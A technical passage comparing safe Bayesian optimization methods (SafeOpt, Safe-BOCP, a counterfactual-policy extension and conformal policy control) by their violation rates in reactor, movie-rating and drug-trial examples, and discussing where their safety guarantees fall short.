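With the correct kernel but too small a norm bound B, SafeOpt's violation rate also exceeded 10 percent. When its assumptions held, SafeOpt had no violations and scored 1.5 points less than Safe-BOCP. An engineer who can supply a valid norm bound therefore gains little by tolerating violations. With the wrong lengthscale, Safe-BOCP scored lower than SafeOpt but stayed within its violation limit.

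In a longer test of 50 trials, with the wrong lengthscale and α = 0.3, Safe-BOCP scored higher than SafeOpt and had a lower rate of unsafe trials. Its score reached 97.5 percent by trial 20, while SafeOpt's leveled off at 94.5 percent, with more than 30 percent of trials unsafe for much of the run. Raising α generally improved Safe-BOCP's score because the agent spent less time confined to the starting set.

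With noisy measurements, the researchers gave SafeOpt a B ten times the true norm. Under the correct kernel, both methods met their safety requirements and their scores differed by at most 5 percent. Under the wrong lengthscale, SafeOpt was unsafe even with this large B, except when the noise was large, because more noise widens its intervals. Safe-BOCP met its requirement at every noise level. The same happened in a simulated chemical reactor, where the agent tuned temperature and acidity.

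In a test with real movie ratings, a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the movie below 4 out of 5. The norm was unknown, so the researchers set B = 3 for SafeOpt, which then recommended some unsafe movies. Safe-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within every limit they tried.

### When the violations happen

A limit on the fraction of unsafe trials suits movie recommendations better than drone flights, where the first crash may end the run. Counting violations also leaves out their severity, so a reading just below the threshold raises the caution level as much as a disaster does.

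The first few trials have limited protection. Applying the proof to the first t trials shows that fewer than

1 + (1 − c₁)/η + a(t − 1)

of them are unsafe. With the settings of the example, this means at most one in the first six, but that one may be the very first. If the run started with c₁ = 0 instead, all of the first three trials could be unsafe. A high initial caution level helps, but the user has to choose it before there is any feedback, much as an engineer has to choose β for SafeOpt.

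Later trials carry a less obvious risk because each safe trial lowers β, even if the agent has only repeated a familiar setting and learned nothing about the rest of the function. After 13 safe trials in the example, β reaches 0, and the agent will test any setting whose posterior mean is above the threshold. The caution level itself is below zero by then, so one violation raises β only to 0.50 and a second to 1.30. Three unsafe trials in a row are therefore possible even after a long run without violations.

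The guarantee does not cover the program's final recommendation either. It applies only to the T trials, and the program picks its recommendation afterward from all the settings it certifies, including ones it has never tested. With noise-free readings, an engineer can avoid this problem by recommending only tested settings.

### Comparing with a treatment nobody gave

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to cases where the agent cannot observe violations directly. In the paper's example, a clinical trial tests new drugs for high blood pressure. A drug is acceptable if it is at most slightly less effective than the standard treatment would have been for the same patient. The trial cannot observe how the standard treatment would have worked, because the patient did not receive it.

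The program estimates it from earlier patients who did. It uses ordinary conformal prediction to calculate an upper limit that the missing outcome stays below with probability 1 − ε, and counts a violation if the new drug does too much worse than this limit. The estimate can miss a violation, so the program applies Zhang and colleagues' update with a stricter target:

α' = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the target is 0.040. With four estimated outcomes, each with ε = 0.01, it drops to 0.010. A run then needs more than 96 trials before the stricter target allows even one violation.

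In tests on the chemical reactor and the movie ratings, Avery and colleagues' method kept violations below the limit, while an optimizer without a safety constraint far exceeded it. Most of the violations the program counted were false alarms. When the permitted shortfall was small, the agent often fell back on the standard treatment.

The online update did not require the earlier patients to be exchangeable with the new ones, but this method does, unless the program can reweight them correctly. The paper's theorem also states that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α, but the update behind it limits only the fraction of unsafe trials over a whole run. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

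Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control offers more protection at the start because it calibrates on data from a policy already known to be safe. It uses this data to limit how many times more likely any action may become under the new policy than under the safe one. This keeps the expected rate of violations below the user's tolerance from the first deployment, without a GP or a norm bound. But an action that the safe policy never takes stays at probability zero under any such limit, so the agent can only shift its preferences among actions that the safe policy already takes.
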